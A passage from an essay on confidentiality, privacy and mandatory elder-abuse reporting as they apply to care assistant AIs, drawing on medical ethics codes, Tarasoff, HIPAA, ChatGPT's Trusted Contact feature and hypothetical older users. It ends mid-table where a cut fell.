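### Confidentiality, privacy and privilege

Confidentiality is the duty not to pass on what someone has shared in trust. Privacy is broader, because it includes whether anyone learns the information at all. A microphone that records Joan crying out after a fall in the bathroom intrudes on her privacy even if nobody plays the recording. When she describes the fall the next morning, she chooses to give up some privacy, and confidentiality then concerns whether the listener passes on her account.

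The US National Association of Social Workers states in *Social Workers' Ethical Responsibilities to Clients* that social workers should not seek private information without a compelling professional reason and should keep confidential whatever a client shares. A device that asked about falls every morning so it could pass the answers to a relative would fail both standards unless the user had agreed.

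Legal privilege is narrower than either. It lets people keep certain conversations out of court, such as those with a lawyer or psychotherapist. Conversations with a tabletop device would not normally qualify. A company could keep Joan's fall secret from Alison for years and still have to produce the recording if a judge ordered it.

### Why secrecy matters

One argument for confidentiality is about respect. Joan described her fall on the understanding that she could decide who else heard about it. Telling Alison would take that decision away from her, which would wrong her even if Alison responded kindly.

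The other argument is that people stop confiding in those who disclose their secrets. The British Medical Association's guidance, *Adults at risk, confidentiality and disclosure of information*, warns that abused patients may avoid doctors they can't trust and so miss chances to get help.

Even a perfect promise of secrecy would not remove some of the reasons people hide serious problems from clinicians. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* reports on two online surveys in which 47.5% and 40.0% of people who had experienced abuse, sexual assault, depression or suicidal thoughts had kept at least one of these from their clinician. More than 70% of those who hid something said they were embarrassed, and more than half didn't want to be judged or lectured.

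Some people keep quiet because they fear that what they say will be passed on. In *Non-disclosing youth*, 25.9% of the young people surveyed gave doubts about confidentiality as a reason for not telling a mental health professional about suicidal thoughts. A patient interviewed for *Hopeless but supported in that hopelessness* left an appointment worrying that the GP would call an ambulance or tell the patient's parents. Not knowing the rules can also keep people quiet. One student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from a counsellor because they were studying in another state and didn't know its reporting laws.

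Those three studies are about suicide, and two are about young people, so they may not apply well to an 82-year-old with a bruise. Research on falls is closer to Joan's case. An 82-year-old woman interviewed in China for *I don't want to be a burden* said she didn't tell her family about falls that weren't serious. A 67-year-old in *Views and experiences of Malaysian older persons about falls and their prevention* kept quiet because worry might raise her husband's blood pressure. Some residents in *There is more to life than risk avoidance* hid their pain to reassure staff and relatives.

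*Attitudes of older people with mild dementia and mild cognitive impairment* describes people whose position resembles Joan's even more closely. Some feared that falling would put them in a care home. Seven said they had never fallen, but in three of those cases the patient or a relative then described something a professional would probably have called a fall. Relatives also reported supervising the person more closely because of the risk, so Joan's fear of what Alison might do is realistic. These interview studies show that many older people already have reasons to hide a fall, and a device that reported every fall would give them another. None of the studies measured whether people disclose less after someone breaks a confidence.

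### Four accepted exceptions

No profession treats confidentiality as absolute. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, sets out the main exceptions in its guidance *Confidentiality* and *Disclosures for the protection of patients and others*.

**Consent.** A doctor may share what a patient agrees to share. Agreement can be implied when the information goes to others treating the patient, but most other purposes need explicit consent. Alison makes a monthly payment but isn't part of a clinical team, so this implied consent doesn't extend to her.

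**Lack of capacity.** If a patient cannot decide who receives her information, doctors may disclose what is of overall benefit to her. They should first consider what she has said she wants and whether the decision could wait until she regains capacity. They can usually assume that she would want those closest to her to know her general condition, unless she has indicated otherwise. If she objects to a disclosure, they should try to persuade her, and should tell her before disclosing anything. If she faces abuse, neglect or other serious harm, the doctor must promptly tell a suitable person or authority, unless doing so would not benefit her overall.

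**A legal duty.** Doctors must disclose what the law requires, such as certain infectious diseases, but only the relevant part. They should tell the patient whenever practicable, unless that would defeat the purpose. In the United States, the best-known duties of this kind for older people come from state laws on reporting elder abuse. The main federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), makes room for them. Under the eCFR's *45 CFR § 164.512*, a provider who reasonably believes that an adult is a victim of abuse or neglect may tell an authorised government agency in any of three situations:

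- a law requires the report
- the victim agrees to it
- a law expressly authorises the report, and either the provider judges it necessary to prevent serious harm, or the victim is incapacitated and an official confirms that waiting would seriously hamper urgent enforcement and that nobody intends to use the information against the victim

The provider must promptly tell the victim about the report unless that would put the victim at risk of serious harm.

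**Serious risk to others.** A doctor may disclose information without consent if silence could expose other people to death or serious harm, for example when a patient who is unfit to drive keeps driving. The benefit of disclosure has to outweigh both the patient's and the public's interest in confidentiality. The GMC tells doctors to consider the damage to trust in the profession as well as the harm to the patient, and to look for a less revealing way to prevent the danger.

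### Tarasoff and its later limits

The most famous case about risk to others is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). In 1969, according to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at the University of California, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to hospital. They detained him briefly but let him go because he seemed rational. Moore's superior ordered staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

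The court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim once they determine, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Reasonable care might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. The majority reasoned that a patient's confidentiality must give way when keeping it would endanger others.

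Psychiatric associations objected that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The court replied that Moore had predicted the killing. It also thought that an unnecessary warning harms a patient much less than unnecessary confinement, so a therapist could justify a warning on weaker evidence. But the harm from a warning depends on what the recipient does next, and a mistaken message to Alison could lead to Joan leaving her house.

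California has since narrowed the duty. Under the California Civil Code's *Section 43.92* (2022), a psychotherapist is liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. *No duty to warn in California* (2014) explains that, since 2013, the duty has been to protect the victim, not necessarily to warn anyone. A therapist who warns the victim and the police gains immunity, but may protect the victim in another way if a warning could make the patient more dangerous.

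Other states differ. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) cites a count by the economist Griffin Edwards in which 33 states required therapists to warn or protect, 11 jurisdictions permitted it and six gave no guidance. An earlier review that used stricter criteria found only 27 with a mandatory duty. "Imminent" has no settled meaning, and commentators' definitions range from a few days to several months. Plaintiffs have begun to ask courts whether an AI company could owe a similar duty.

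The duty to warn may also have increased homicides. In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) compared homicide rates as states adopted different rules, and estimates that mandatory duties to warn raised the rate by 5%. He suggests that violent patients may avoid treatment that would have helped them. The estimate is a serious reason to worry about the harm from breaking confidences, but we can't tell from homicide rates what patients told their therapists, and reviewers disagree about which states had a mandatory duty.

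How a professional breaks a confidence matters too. In research that Johnson and colleagues cite, therapists who first discussed a warning with the patient reported that it helped the relationship or made no difference. Warnings without that discussion damaged it. Therapists may find it easier to have the discussion with patients who already trust them, which could explain some of the difference. Even so, telling people first has little downside unless it would put someone in danger.

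### When only the user is at risk

Professional rules differ when an adult with capacity refuses disclosure and nobody else is in danger. The GMC wants doctors to explore the patient's reasons, explain the risks and encourage her to reconsider. They should then usually accept her answer, even if it leaves her at risk of death. They may depart from this in a "very exceptional" case, when disclosure could prevent a serious crime against her, such as murder, and there is clear evidence of imminent harm and no less intrusive way to prevent it. The GMC calls this an uncertain area of law. Scotland goes further than the rest of the UK, because a 2007 Act can require health boards to tell the local council about an adult at risk of harm, even if she has capacity and objects.

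American rules allow more disclosure. The NASW code lifts the expectation of confidentiality when disclosure is necessary to prevent "serious, foreseeable, and imminent harm" to the client or others. Social workers should reveal as little as possible and, where feasible, tell the client beforehand. HIPAA similarly lets a provider disclose information to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to "a person", which can include the patient. The recipient must be reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat. HIPAA permits this disclosure but does not require it, and any disclosure must also be consistent with other laws and professional ethics.

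*Tarasoff* doesn't require therapists to tell a family about a patient's risk to herself. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), Tammy Bellah's parents sued her psychiatrist after she died of an overdose. He had written in his notes that she was disposed to suicide, and they argued that he should have told them. The judges of the California Court of Appeal accepted that a psychiatrist has a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent a patient's suicide. But they held that *Tarasoff* concerned violence against others, and worried that a duty to reveal suicidal tendencies could interfere with treatment.

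The case for telling someone else is strongest when a person is suicidal, because the crisis may pass and death can't be reversed. But a capable adult may refuse even life-saving treatment, as C did at Broadmoor when he refused to have his leg amputated. Since his doctors couldn't operate without his consent, it would be strange to let them tell his relatives so that they could keep pressing him to agree.

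A defender of disclosure could reply that a phone call is much milder than an operation, and that relatives may offer help the patient hadn't considered. But a doctor can usually describe that help and ask whether she wants it. The GMC's position is therefore more convincing where a refusal is informed and settled. The American exceptions are easier to defend where a crisis casts doubt on whether the person is choosing freely or has capacity. Intervening for that reason is soft paternalism, which would cover many suicidal emergencies but very few cases of hip pain.

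### Whom HIPAA binds

HIPAA probably doesn't apply to the device that asks Joan about her blood pressure tablets, though she may assume it has to keep her secrets as a nurse would. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the law binds health plans, clearinghouses that convert health data into standard formats, and health care providers who use standard electronic transactions, such as insurance claims. It also binds their "business associates", which handle patients' information on their behalf. The department has no authority under HIPAA over most other businesses.

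Whether HIPAA covers an app's developer depends on whom the developer works for, not how medical the information is. HHS's *Health App Use Scenarios & HIPAA* (2016) gives the example of a woman who downloads an app and enters her own blood glucose readings. HIPAA doesn't cover the developer, even if her doctor recommended the app and she uses it to send the doctor a summary. If the doctor's practice hires the developer to monitor patients, HIPAA does apply. One company can sell two versions of the same app, one covered and one not.

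Alison bought Joan's assistant directly, so HIPAA most likely doesn't cover it. If Joan's hospital hired the same manufacturer to track her blood pressure at home, HIPAA would cover that service. Consumer protection and state privacy laws may still limit what the company does with Joan's data, but HIPAA's rule on families would not help her, even though she has already objected. Under that rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a provider who can ask a capable patient before telling a relative must get her agreement, give her a chance to object, or reasonably infer that she doesn't object.

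### Permission given in advance

A user can settle some of these questions by giving advance permission, which is consent to a report that someone may need to make later. The General Medical Council advises doctors to find out early what a patient wants them to share, with whom and in what circumstances, and to write it down. It considers this particularly important for patients who may lose capacity.

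Joan's agreement that Alison could hear "how I'm getting on" names a person but leaves out the other two details. A better permission might be: "Tell Alison if I'm on the floor and haven't answered you for ten minutes. Don't tell her about falls I get up from." Joan could think it over calmly and change the ten minutes to five. In an emergency, the assistant would then only have to detect whether she was on the floor and silent, which is much easier than judging her capacity.

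ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, announced in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) on 7 May, is a prominent example of advance permission in a general chatbot. It covers only suicide and self-harm, and works like this:

1. **Nomination.** An adult user names one other adult in the settings.
2. **Acceptance.** That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can choose someone else.
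3. **Detection.** Automated systems look for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. **Warning.** ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
5. **Human review.** A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation. OpenAI aims to finish within an hour.
6. **Notice.** If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or app. It gives the general reason and asks them to check in, without quotations or transcripts.
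7. **Removal.** The user can remove or change the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, reviewers don't see the conversation and the contact isn't notified unless the user has first received the warning. This follows the social workers' practice of telling the client first, and it gives a frightened person the chance to make the call herself. The brief notice to the contact also follows the social workers' rule of revealing as little as possible.

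Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell how well the feature works. The company's announcement and help article give no figures on how many people have named a contact, how many notices have gone out, how many were mistaken or what happened next. OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service. It would do nothing about Joan's fall, and a review within the hour would come too late for someone who has already taken an overdose.

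### Withdrawing permission in a crisis

Maurice Webb, a hypothetical 76-year-old user, has bipolar disorder. Whenever he is deeply depressed, he becomes convinced that his sister Carol would be better off without him, and he stops answering her calls. While he is well, he names Carol as his contact and adds an instruction: "If I talk about killing myself and tell you to drop Carol, tell her anyway."

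Philosophers and psychiatrists call advance permission to override one's own later refusal a Ulysses contract. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, plug their own ears and ignore any order to untie him. In psychiatry, a patient might agree in advance to hospital treatment during a future episode, even if she refuses it at the time.

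Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed people with bipolar disorder in the UK, and 82% of the 565 who explained their views supported these contracts. Most supporters said that illness distorted their thinking in a recognisable way. Respondents chose to take part, so they may differ from other patients, but their reason is a good one. Maurice has been through this before and can describe what will happen to his judgement better than a stranger could.

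Dresser, Dworkin's critic on dementia, argued in 1982 against enforcing contracts that commit people to psychiatric hospitals. One danger is that doctors will mistake an ordinary change of mind for the predicted illness. Maurice might remove Carol while he is well because they have quarrelled over their mother's house. If he has capacity, that decision should count, whatever he wrote earlier. Social workers likewise have to tell clients that they can withdraw consent.

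Maurice's instruction is easier to accept than one agreeing to hospital admission, because it involves much less. It should still apply only when there is real reason to doubt his capacity, which software is poor at judging. A short delay would avoid some of this difficulty. If Maurice had chosen this option while well, and tried to remove Carol during a conversation about killing himself, the removal would take effect the next day. Before then, a trained person would read the conversation and decide whether to call her. At any other time, he could remove her at once.

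ChatGPT has no such option. Users can always remove their contact, but OpenAI's announcement and help article don't explain what happens if someone removes the contact after the warning but before reviewers finish.

### When the contact is the danger

A delay that protects Maurice could harm someone else. Suppose a woman named her husband as her contact ten years into their marriage, and he now controls her money and visitors. If a notice left out the transcripts, he couldn't read what she has written about him, but he would still learn that she may be suicidal. He could use that to persuade relatives that she can't manage her own affairs.

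Under HIPAA, a provider who reports suspected abuse need not inform the patient's personal representative if the provider reasonably believes that the representative is responsible for the abuse and that telling them would be against the patient's interests. The brokerage rule on trusted contacts makes a similar exception. ChatGPT allows only one contact per account, so if that contact is dangerous to the user, OpenAI has no second contact to notify.

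A care assistant AI should let users name at least two contacts and choose what each is told about. Anyone who says she is afraid of a contact should be able to remove him immediately, without the assistant notifying him, even if she has chosen a delay. Maurice could exploit this by falsely claiming to be afraid of Carol. The loophole is worth accepting because the assistant could still offer Maurice a crisis line or his second contact, whereas notifying a violent husband might put his wife in danger that evening.

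### Agreeing for the family's sake

Older people often accept a device because a son or daughter wants them to. That alone doesn't make their consent invalid. Joan may not care about fall alerts but agree to them because Alison sleeps badly, and doing something for one's daughter is a good reason. But if Alison had said that Joan must accept the alerts or move out of her home, Joan might not be choosing freely.

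The setting in which Joan agrees to the alerts also matters, because Alison is probably holding the phone, reading out the questions and pressing "yes". The company could have the assistant ask Joan again a few days later, when she is alone, and let her decline without notifying Alison. The assistant could repeat the question every six months or so. Joan should also be able to refuse the alerts and still keep her reminders and phone calls.

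The company also needs to decide whom it is serving. Under the NASW code, social workers who serve several members of a family should make clear to everyone which members are clients. Joan and Alison have never had that conversation, so each may reasonably believe the assistant is on her side.

### Should the assistant tell Alison?

On the facts so far, the assistant should not tell Alison about the fall. Joan agreed only vaguely at set-up, and she specifically refused on Wednesday morning. Even if she had once agreed to alerts about every fall, she could withdraw that permission while she had capacity. Her early memory loss is not enough to show that she lacks it. Nobody else is in danger, and no law requires a report about an ordinary slip in the bathroom.

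The American exception for harm to oneself doesn't apply either. A fractured hip would be serious, and another fall is foreseeable, but Joan is walking and nothing suggests imminent harm. Alison would also be an odd person to tell in an emergency, since she lives three hours away and a doctor could examine the hip today.

The assistant can still do a lot for Joan while keeping her secret. It can ask why she doesn't want Alison to know, and explain that people sometimes walk on a broken hip. It can ask whether she felt dizzy before she fell, since her blood pressure tablets might be the cause, and offer to ring the surgery. Joan may well accept, because she objects to Alison's plans, not to medical help. The assistant might also mention once that Alison could take the news better from Joan now than from a hospital later.

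It is harder for the assistant to keep the fall private when Alison opens the app and asks whether her mother had a good night. Answering "yes" would be a lie, and "I can't discuss that" would reveal the fall if the assistant had talked freely every other morning. The GMC warns doctors that merely confirming or denying a relative's suspicions can reveal a secret. The assistant therefore needs to give the same answer every day, such as "I leave that sort of news to Joan". The company should also tell Alison at set-up that her mother can switch off alerts without notice, so that Alison never takes silence as proof that all is well.

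Alison can still talk to the assistant. A doctor may listen to a worried relative without breaching confidentiality, though the doctor may later need to tell the patient what the relative said. If Alison mentions that her mother was limping on a video call, the assistant could tell Joan that Alison has noticed and ask again about the doctor.

Suppose instead that Joan takes a blood thinner and did hit her head. Bleeding inside the skull can develop over hours, so the threat could be serious and imminent. The assistant should tell her this plainly and urge her to let it call for help. If she understood and still refused, a British doctor would usually have to accept her refusal, while an American social worker could call for help anyway. If she became drowsy or confused, she might no longer be able to decide, and the assistant should call an ambulance under either set of rules.

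## Mandatory reporting of elder abuse and self-neglect

Confidentiality rules mostly allow professionals to disclose a secret but don't require them to. US elder abuse laws often do require disclosure, by creating mandated reporters, people who must report suspected abuse. If Joan's aide saw Alison hit her, the aide would probably have to tell the authorities in most states, whatever Joan wanted.

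### Who has to report, and about whom

States began to pass mandatory reporting laws for elder abuse in the late 1970s, largely by copying their child abuse laws. By 1990, 42 states and the District of Columbia had one. Kohn, Jiang and colleagues (2025) find in *Mandated Reporting of Elder Abuse* that every state now requires reports in at least some situations.

Sixteen states require nearly everyone to report. Other counts give 14 or 15, probably because exemptions make some laws hard to classify. Most of the remaining states list the professions that must report. Doctors and nurses are on almost every list, usually alongside social workers, police officers and carers. About 20 states add banks or other financial firms, four add lawyers, and Arkansas adds animal control officers. New York and Pennsylvania have much narrower duties.

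States also differ in whom the duty protects. Most require reports only about adults with a disability or a similar limitation, but some of these count advanced age as a limitation. In about half the states, age or the difficulties that come with it can be enough to bring an adult under the duty.

| State | Who must report | About whom |
|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island | Anyone | Anyone aged 60 or over |
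| Florida | Anyone | Adults whose disability or infirmity impairs their ability to look after or protect themselves |
| Connecticut | Listed professions | Any resident aged 60 or over |
| Alaska | Listed professions | Adults who can't meet their own needs or seek help, for reasons that include illness and advanced age |

Nearly all states require reports of past abuse even when no danger remains, so a nurse may have to report abuse by a patient's late husband. Illinois is an exception and requires reports only of abuse within the previous 12 months.

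Prosecutors rarely enforce these laws. Kohn and colleagues cite a study of Iowa that found four charges of failing to report in about a decade. Courts dismissed three, and the fourth ended in a fine. Lawsuits may be a bigger worry for professionals. Minnesota lets vulnerable adults sue mandated reporters who fail to report, and Washington's Supreme Court allowed such a claim in 2016, but Alaska's highest court has refused to allow one.

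### From report to closed case

Most reports go to Adult Protective Services (APS). The latest national figures are for the year to September 2023, in the Administration for Community Living's *Adult Maltreatment Report 2023*. Procedures vary by state, but a case usually goes like this:

1. **Intake.** Someone rings a hotline. A worker asks who is at risk, who may be responsible, where it happened and what kind of harm the caller suspects. APS received 1.53 million reports that year.
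2. **Screening.** The agency checks whether state law covers this person, place and kind of harm. It accepted 58% of reports. It can refer the others elsewhere, for example to the police or a licensing body.
3. **Investigation.** In most cases this starts within a day. An investigator assesses the person's needs and may speak to relatives, carers and others.
4. **Finding.** The agency decides whether the evidence supports the allegation. Two-thirds of programmes ask whether it is more likely than not. Agencies confirmed at least one allegation for 35% of the 876,000 people they investigated.
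5. **Services.** The agency may arrange help such as home care, often even when it hasn't confirmed any abuse. About 46% of people with a confirmed allegation received services through APS.
6. **Closure.** Half of all cases close within 43 days of the investigation starting.

A capable person can usually refuse adult protective services. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Adult Protective Services* (2026), these services are voluntary unless a court finds that someone can't make sound decisions about her own health and safety. But she can't block the report, and she may not be able to stop the investigation. In Wisconsin, for example, investigators can obtain an older person's bank records without her consent and bring a police officer to her home. A relative accused of abuse, such as her son, may learn of the accusation before she declines any services.

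The first federal rules for adult protective services, issued in 2024, set some national standards that states must meet by May 2028. States will still decide whom their programmes serve and what counts as abuse.

### England's duty to enquire

England has no general law requiring people to report the abuse of adults. Section 42 of the Care Act 2014 instead places a duty on local councils. A council must make enquiries when it has reasonable cause to suspect that an adult in its area meets three conditions:

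- she needs care and support, whether or not the council provides it
- she is experiencing abuse or neglect, or is at risk of it
- her needs leave her unable to protect herself

The council then decides whether action is needed and who should take it. Its duty doesn't depend on her consent, but under official guidance, it should involve her and ask what she wants to happen. Section 42 gives it no power to enter her home by force or make her accept help.

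A fit woman of 80 whose son steals from her may fall outside section 42, because no care need stops her from going to the police. In Rhode Island, even her hairdresser would have to report him. Contracts or codes of conduct often require professionals in England to raise concerns, but leave them more room for judgement. Many other countries have considered mandatory reporting but chosen advocacy based on victims' rights instead, according to the Administration for Community Living's *Mandated Reporting of Abuse of Older Adults and Adults with Disabilities*.

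### The argument for requiring reports

The case for a legal duty has six premises:

1. Many older people suffer abuse that they can't or won't report themselves.
2. People around them notice some of it and keep quiet.
3. A legal duty makes those people more likely to report.
4. With more reports, agencies confirm more abuse.
5. When an agency steps in, the victim usually ends up safer or better off.
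6. Those gains outweigh the harm that reports do to people who weren't abused or didn't want help.

The first two are well supported. Kohn and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of people aged 60 or over who live at home without substantial cognitive impairment experience abuse each year. In the 30 states that record who made each report, fewer than 5% of investigations followed a report from the older person concerned. Witnesses also fail to report abuse. In a 1990 study of Alabama emergency departments, licensed practical nurses said they had seen more mistreatment than doctors or registered nurses said they had, but none of these practical nurses had reported a case.

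Those practical nurses were already mandated reporters, which counts against the third premise. Kohn and colleagues found five studies of whether mandates increase reporting, and classify two as finding an increase and three as finding none:

- Fredriksen (1989) compared the first six months of Washington State's law with the same months a year earlier. Reports nearly doubled, though the publicity around a new law may have caused a temporary surge.
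- Jogerst and colleagues (2003) found more reports in states with mandates, but suggested that public education and staff training might explain part of the difference.
- Daly and colleagues (2003) found no significant difference between states with and without mandates. Only six states had none, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.
- Carey and colleagues (2018) found no significant rise in reports of financial exploitation as states adopted mandates.
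- The Alabama study is the fifth. Kohn and colleagues list it among those that found no effect, but they also acknowledge that its design couldn't show one.

Without the Alabama study, two studies remain on each side. Kohn and colleagues suspect that any increase fades, and cite research on child abuse reporting in Western Australia. But reports there tripled after a new law and then held steady, which looks like a lasting increase.

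The fourth premise has more support than Kohn and colleagues allow. They report that states with mandates investigate more, but that mandates don't significantly change the share of cases that agencies confirm, and they take this as a sign that the extra reports may lack merit. But if the share stays the same while investigations increase, agencies confirm more cases. For example, if an agency confirms 30 of 100 cases and a mandate raises its investigations to 150, it would confirm 45 at the same rate. It would also investigate 105 people without confirming anything, up from 70.

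Confirmation is a rough measure of whether abuse happened, because it depends partly on which agency investigates. California's 58 counties work under one reporting law but confirm very different shares of cases, which researchers attribute to uneven training, guidelines and resources. Funding is short everywhere. States estimated they spent $480 million on adult protective services (APS) in 2022, less than $600 for each report they accepted.

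The fifth premise has the least support. Kohn and colleagues found no study that directly tests whether mandatory reporting makes older people safer. In a survey they cite of abuse victims who had received APS services in several states, nearly half felt no safer afterwards and about 30% weren't satisfied. Many of the others presumably felt safer, but the survey can't show how they would have fared without APS.

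Some people lose their homes after being reported. In a New Jersey study of 211 APS clients, 74 moved into nursing homes or other institutions. The figures are much lower in Wisconsin, where 5% of reported cases involved a protective placement and 7% involved a referral for guardianship, in which a court gives someone else control of a person's decisions. APS clients are often ill, and many might have moved anyway, but Joan would still want to know those figures before anyone reported on her.

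Nobody can properly weigh the sixth premise without better evidence for the fifth. Kohn and colleagues conclude that the research doesn't justify broad mandates. Because they don't expect states to repeal the mandates, they recommend narrowing them, for example by not requiring reports about capable people who object. A lack of studies doesn't show that mandates fail, but reporting a capable adult against her wishes overrides an important interest of hers, so people who favour such reporting should have to show that it helps. That demand is less persuasive when the victim can't judge the danger or ask for help, because respecting her wishes might leave her with nobody to protect her.

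### Why APS professionals support the mandate

Most APS professionals support mandatory reporting. Nancy Alterio, who directs the Massachusetts agency that investigates abuse of disabled people, argues in the federal brief that people can't run their own lives unless they are safe, and that silence gives the abuser power. A mandate can also protect reporters. A nurse can tell an angry family that the law required her to report, and she doesn't have to be certain of abuse before she does.

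The brief adds that confidentiality rules usually prevent APS from telling reporters the outcome of a case. A doctor may think nothing was done when the agency has arranged help or the patient has turned it down. Not knowing the outcome could make professionals too pessimistic about reporting, but it can't explain why victims so often say they feel no safer.

Alterio's argument is strongest for someone whose abuser controls her phone and visitors, since she may be unable to ask for help, but it holds only if the report leads to safety. Reporting can also lead people to stop confiding in their doctors. APS workers are unlikely to see this, one of the main harms of reporting, because they meet only people whose cases were reported. In one survey of 336 Alabama physicians, 29% thought reporting would damage their relationship with the patient.

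Leigh Ann Davis of The Arc, a US disability organisation, worries in the same brief that mandatory reporting takes away a victim's control of her own story. Davis suggests that mandated reporters explain their duty in plain language and offer to make the report together with the victim, which would help under any law. A care assistant AI could give that explanation at set-up by telling the user which disclosures a person might read and have to pass on.

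### Self-neglect

Self-neglect is a failure to meet one's own basic needs for food, hygiene, safety or medical care. Of the 303,000 people for whom Adult Protective Services (APS) agencies confirmed an allegation in 2023, about 198,000 were neglecting themselves, more than four times as many as were financially exploited. Agencies confirmed 46% of self-neglect allegations but only 15% of those about financial exploitation, probably because investigators can see an empty fridge but need records to prove a theft.

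In cases of self-neglect, the person being reported is also the person the report is meant to protect. There is no abuser to stop, and nobody is threatening her into silence. Unless her behaviour endangers others, for example by creating a fire risk, the only reason to report her is her own good. Reporting her for that reason is soft paternalism if she can't make the decision herself and hard paternalism if she can.

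Whether someone must report self-neglect therefore depends heavily on how the state defines it. The definition used in federal data requires an inability to care for oneself because of impairment or diminished capacity. Wisconsin's definition covers anyone responsible for her own care who fails to obtain it and is in significant danger as a result. An able-bodied man with full capacity who lives on tinned soup among piles of old newspapers isn't neglecting himself under the first definition, but he might be under the second if his health were in serious danger. New Hampshire, Rhode Island and Wyoming require nearly everyone to report self-neglect, so his neighbours there could have to report him if he met the state's definition.

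A report might help an older user who neglects himself, since self-neglect cases are the most likely to close after Adult Protective Services (APS) has provided services. But an assistant could offer to arrange many of the same services and let him choose. Kohn and colleagues warn that reporters can mistake poverty for neglect, and someone who has no food because he has no money needs help paying for it. They also cite research in which referral to APS, for self-neglect or mistreatment, was among the strongest predictors of entering a nursing home. People who can't look after themselves are more likely to need one, so the referral may not be the cause.

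Leaving him alone can also be a mistake if nobody has checked whether he can make that choice, as happened in some of the English safeguarding cases. If the man with the newspapers stopped eating or no longer knew what month it was, the assistant should try to get a clinician to see him. A report to APS would make sense if he couldn't understand the danger and nobody closer could help.

On the facts so far, neither Joan nor Desmond is neglecting themselves. Desmond takes a risk when he climbs the stairs, but that is not a failure to obtain food or care. Joan is closer to self-neglect because nobody has examined her hip, but a bruise she can walk on is hardly a significant danger.

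### Wisconsin's exception

Irene Novak, an invented user, is 81 and lives in Milwaukee with her son Peter. She has severe arthritis, and he cooks for her and drives her to appointments. Since the spring he has used her bank card to take about $9,000 of her savings. She tells her visiting nurse about the money, then begs the nurse not to report him. She says she will end up in a nursing home if he goes to prison.

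In Rhode Island the nurse would have to report Peter, as would anyone else who found out. Wisconsin's mandated reporters include health care providers, social workers, counsellors and employees of organisations that the state health department licenses. Under the statute published by the Wisconsin Legislature, the nurse has to work through these questions:

1. **Has Irene asked her to report?** If so, the nurse must. Irene has asked for the opposite.
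2. **Is Irene at imminent risk of serious bodily harm, death, sexual assault or significant property loss?** Peter still has the card, so she probably is.
3. **Is she also unable to make an informed judgement about reporting it?** Irene knows how much has gone and what she might lose by reporting him. If she has capacity, the risk to her creates no duty to report.
4. **Is Peter putting another older person at similar risk?** If he also manages his aunt's money and is stealing from her, the nurse may have a duty despite Irene's plea.
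5. **If there is a duty, would a report still be against Irene's best interests?** If the nurse believes so, she doesn't have to report, but she must write her reasons in Irene's file.

The law's best-interests exception is well known, but it matters most for people who can't judge for themselves, because a capable person's refusal will often decide the case at the third question. Under the state's guidance, which Kohn and colleagues summarise, professionals should consider the person's wishes, the importance of keeping her trust, and whether a report might achieve nothing, increase the danger, or cause distress out of proportion to any protection it brings.

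Suppose Irene has moderate dementia and can't follow what is happening to her savings. Her plea still counts, and losing Peter's help would be a real harm. But she may need the money he is taking to pay for other care, and she can't protect it. The nurse should report, and tell the agency how much Irene depends on him. The exception would fit better if Peter had already moved out, the bank had refunded the money and a trustworthy daughter had taken charge of the account. An investigation might then only make Irene relive the abuse. Most other states with a duty covering her would still require the report, because the abuse took place.

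The third question covers only whether Irene can make an *informed* judgement, but she also needs to be free to make it. If Peter has said he will put her in a home unless she keeps quiet, she may understand everything and still be acting out of fear, like the parents in the DL case. The nurse might then have no duty to report, but she still could, because Wisconsin lets anyone report facts that would make a reasonable person suspect abuse. However, HIPAA also limits what a health care provider may disclose. The nurse should first talk to Irene alone.

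Critics could object that "best interests" gives busy professionals an easy excuse not to report. No official reviews the nurse's judgement, although Irene could sue if it was unreasonable and harmed her. Having to write down reasons helps a little. Kohn and colleagues recommend Wisconsin's law as a possible model, but they also call for research comparing its results with those of broad mandates like Rhode Island's. Until someone does that research, the case for Wisconsin's law is mainly that it respects capable people, not that it keeps them safer.

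### Does "any person" include an AI company?

Irene might tell her tabletop assistant, rather than the nurse, about Peter. In Wisconsin, a company that only sells the device isn't on the list of mandated reporters. In a state that requires "any person" to report, it is much less clear whether the company must do so, and the question appears to be untested in court.

The software has no duty to report because it isn't a legal person. A law that requires everyone to report could apply to an employee who reads Irene's words, though if the employee worked in another state, there might be a dispute over which state's law governed. In states that list professions, the duty would depend on the employee's job. A nurse at a home care agency who reads a flagged transcript is much more likely to be a mandated reporter than a software engineer. Even then, Wisconsin's duty applies to professionals who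 have "seen" the older person in the course of their work, and a court might not count reading a transcript.

Where a reporting law applies to any "person", the company may have its own duty to report, because state codes usually define "person" to include corporations unless the context suggests otherwise. New Mexico's law supports that reading, because it binds any person "including financial institutions". Wyoming's law covers "any person or agency". Indiana and Utah instead use "an individual", which ordinarily means a human being, so companies there are probably exempt even if their staff aren't.

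The wording of the "any person" laws slightly favours including companies. A company could reasonably argue that legislatures name businesses when they want them to report, as many have done with banks, and that New Mexico wouldn't have needed to mention financial institutions if "any person" already covered every firm. But the legislature may have mentioned them only to remove doubt.

The second problem is whether a machine's detection gives anyone "reason to believe" that abuse is happening. This probably depends on what the software detected and who saw it.

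| What happened | The case for a duty | The case against |
|---|---|---|
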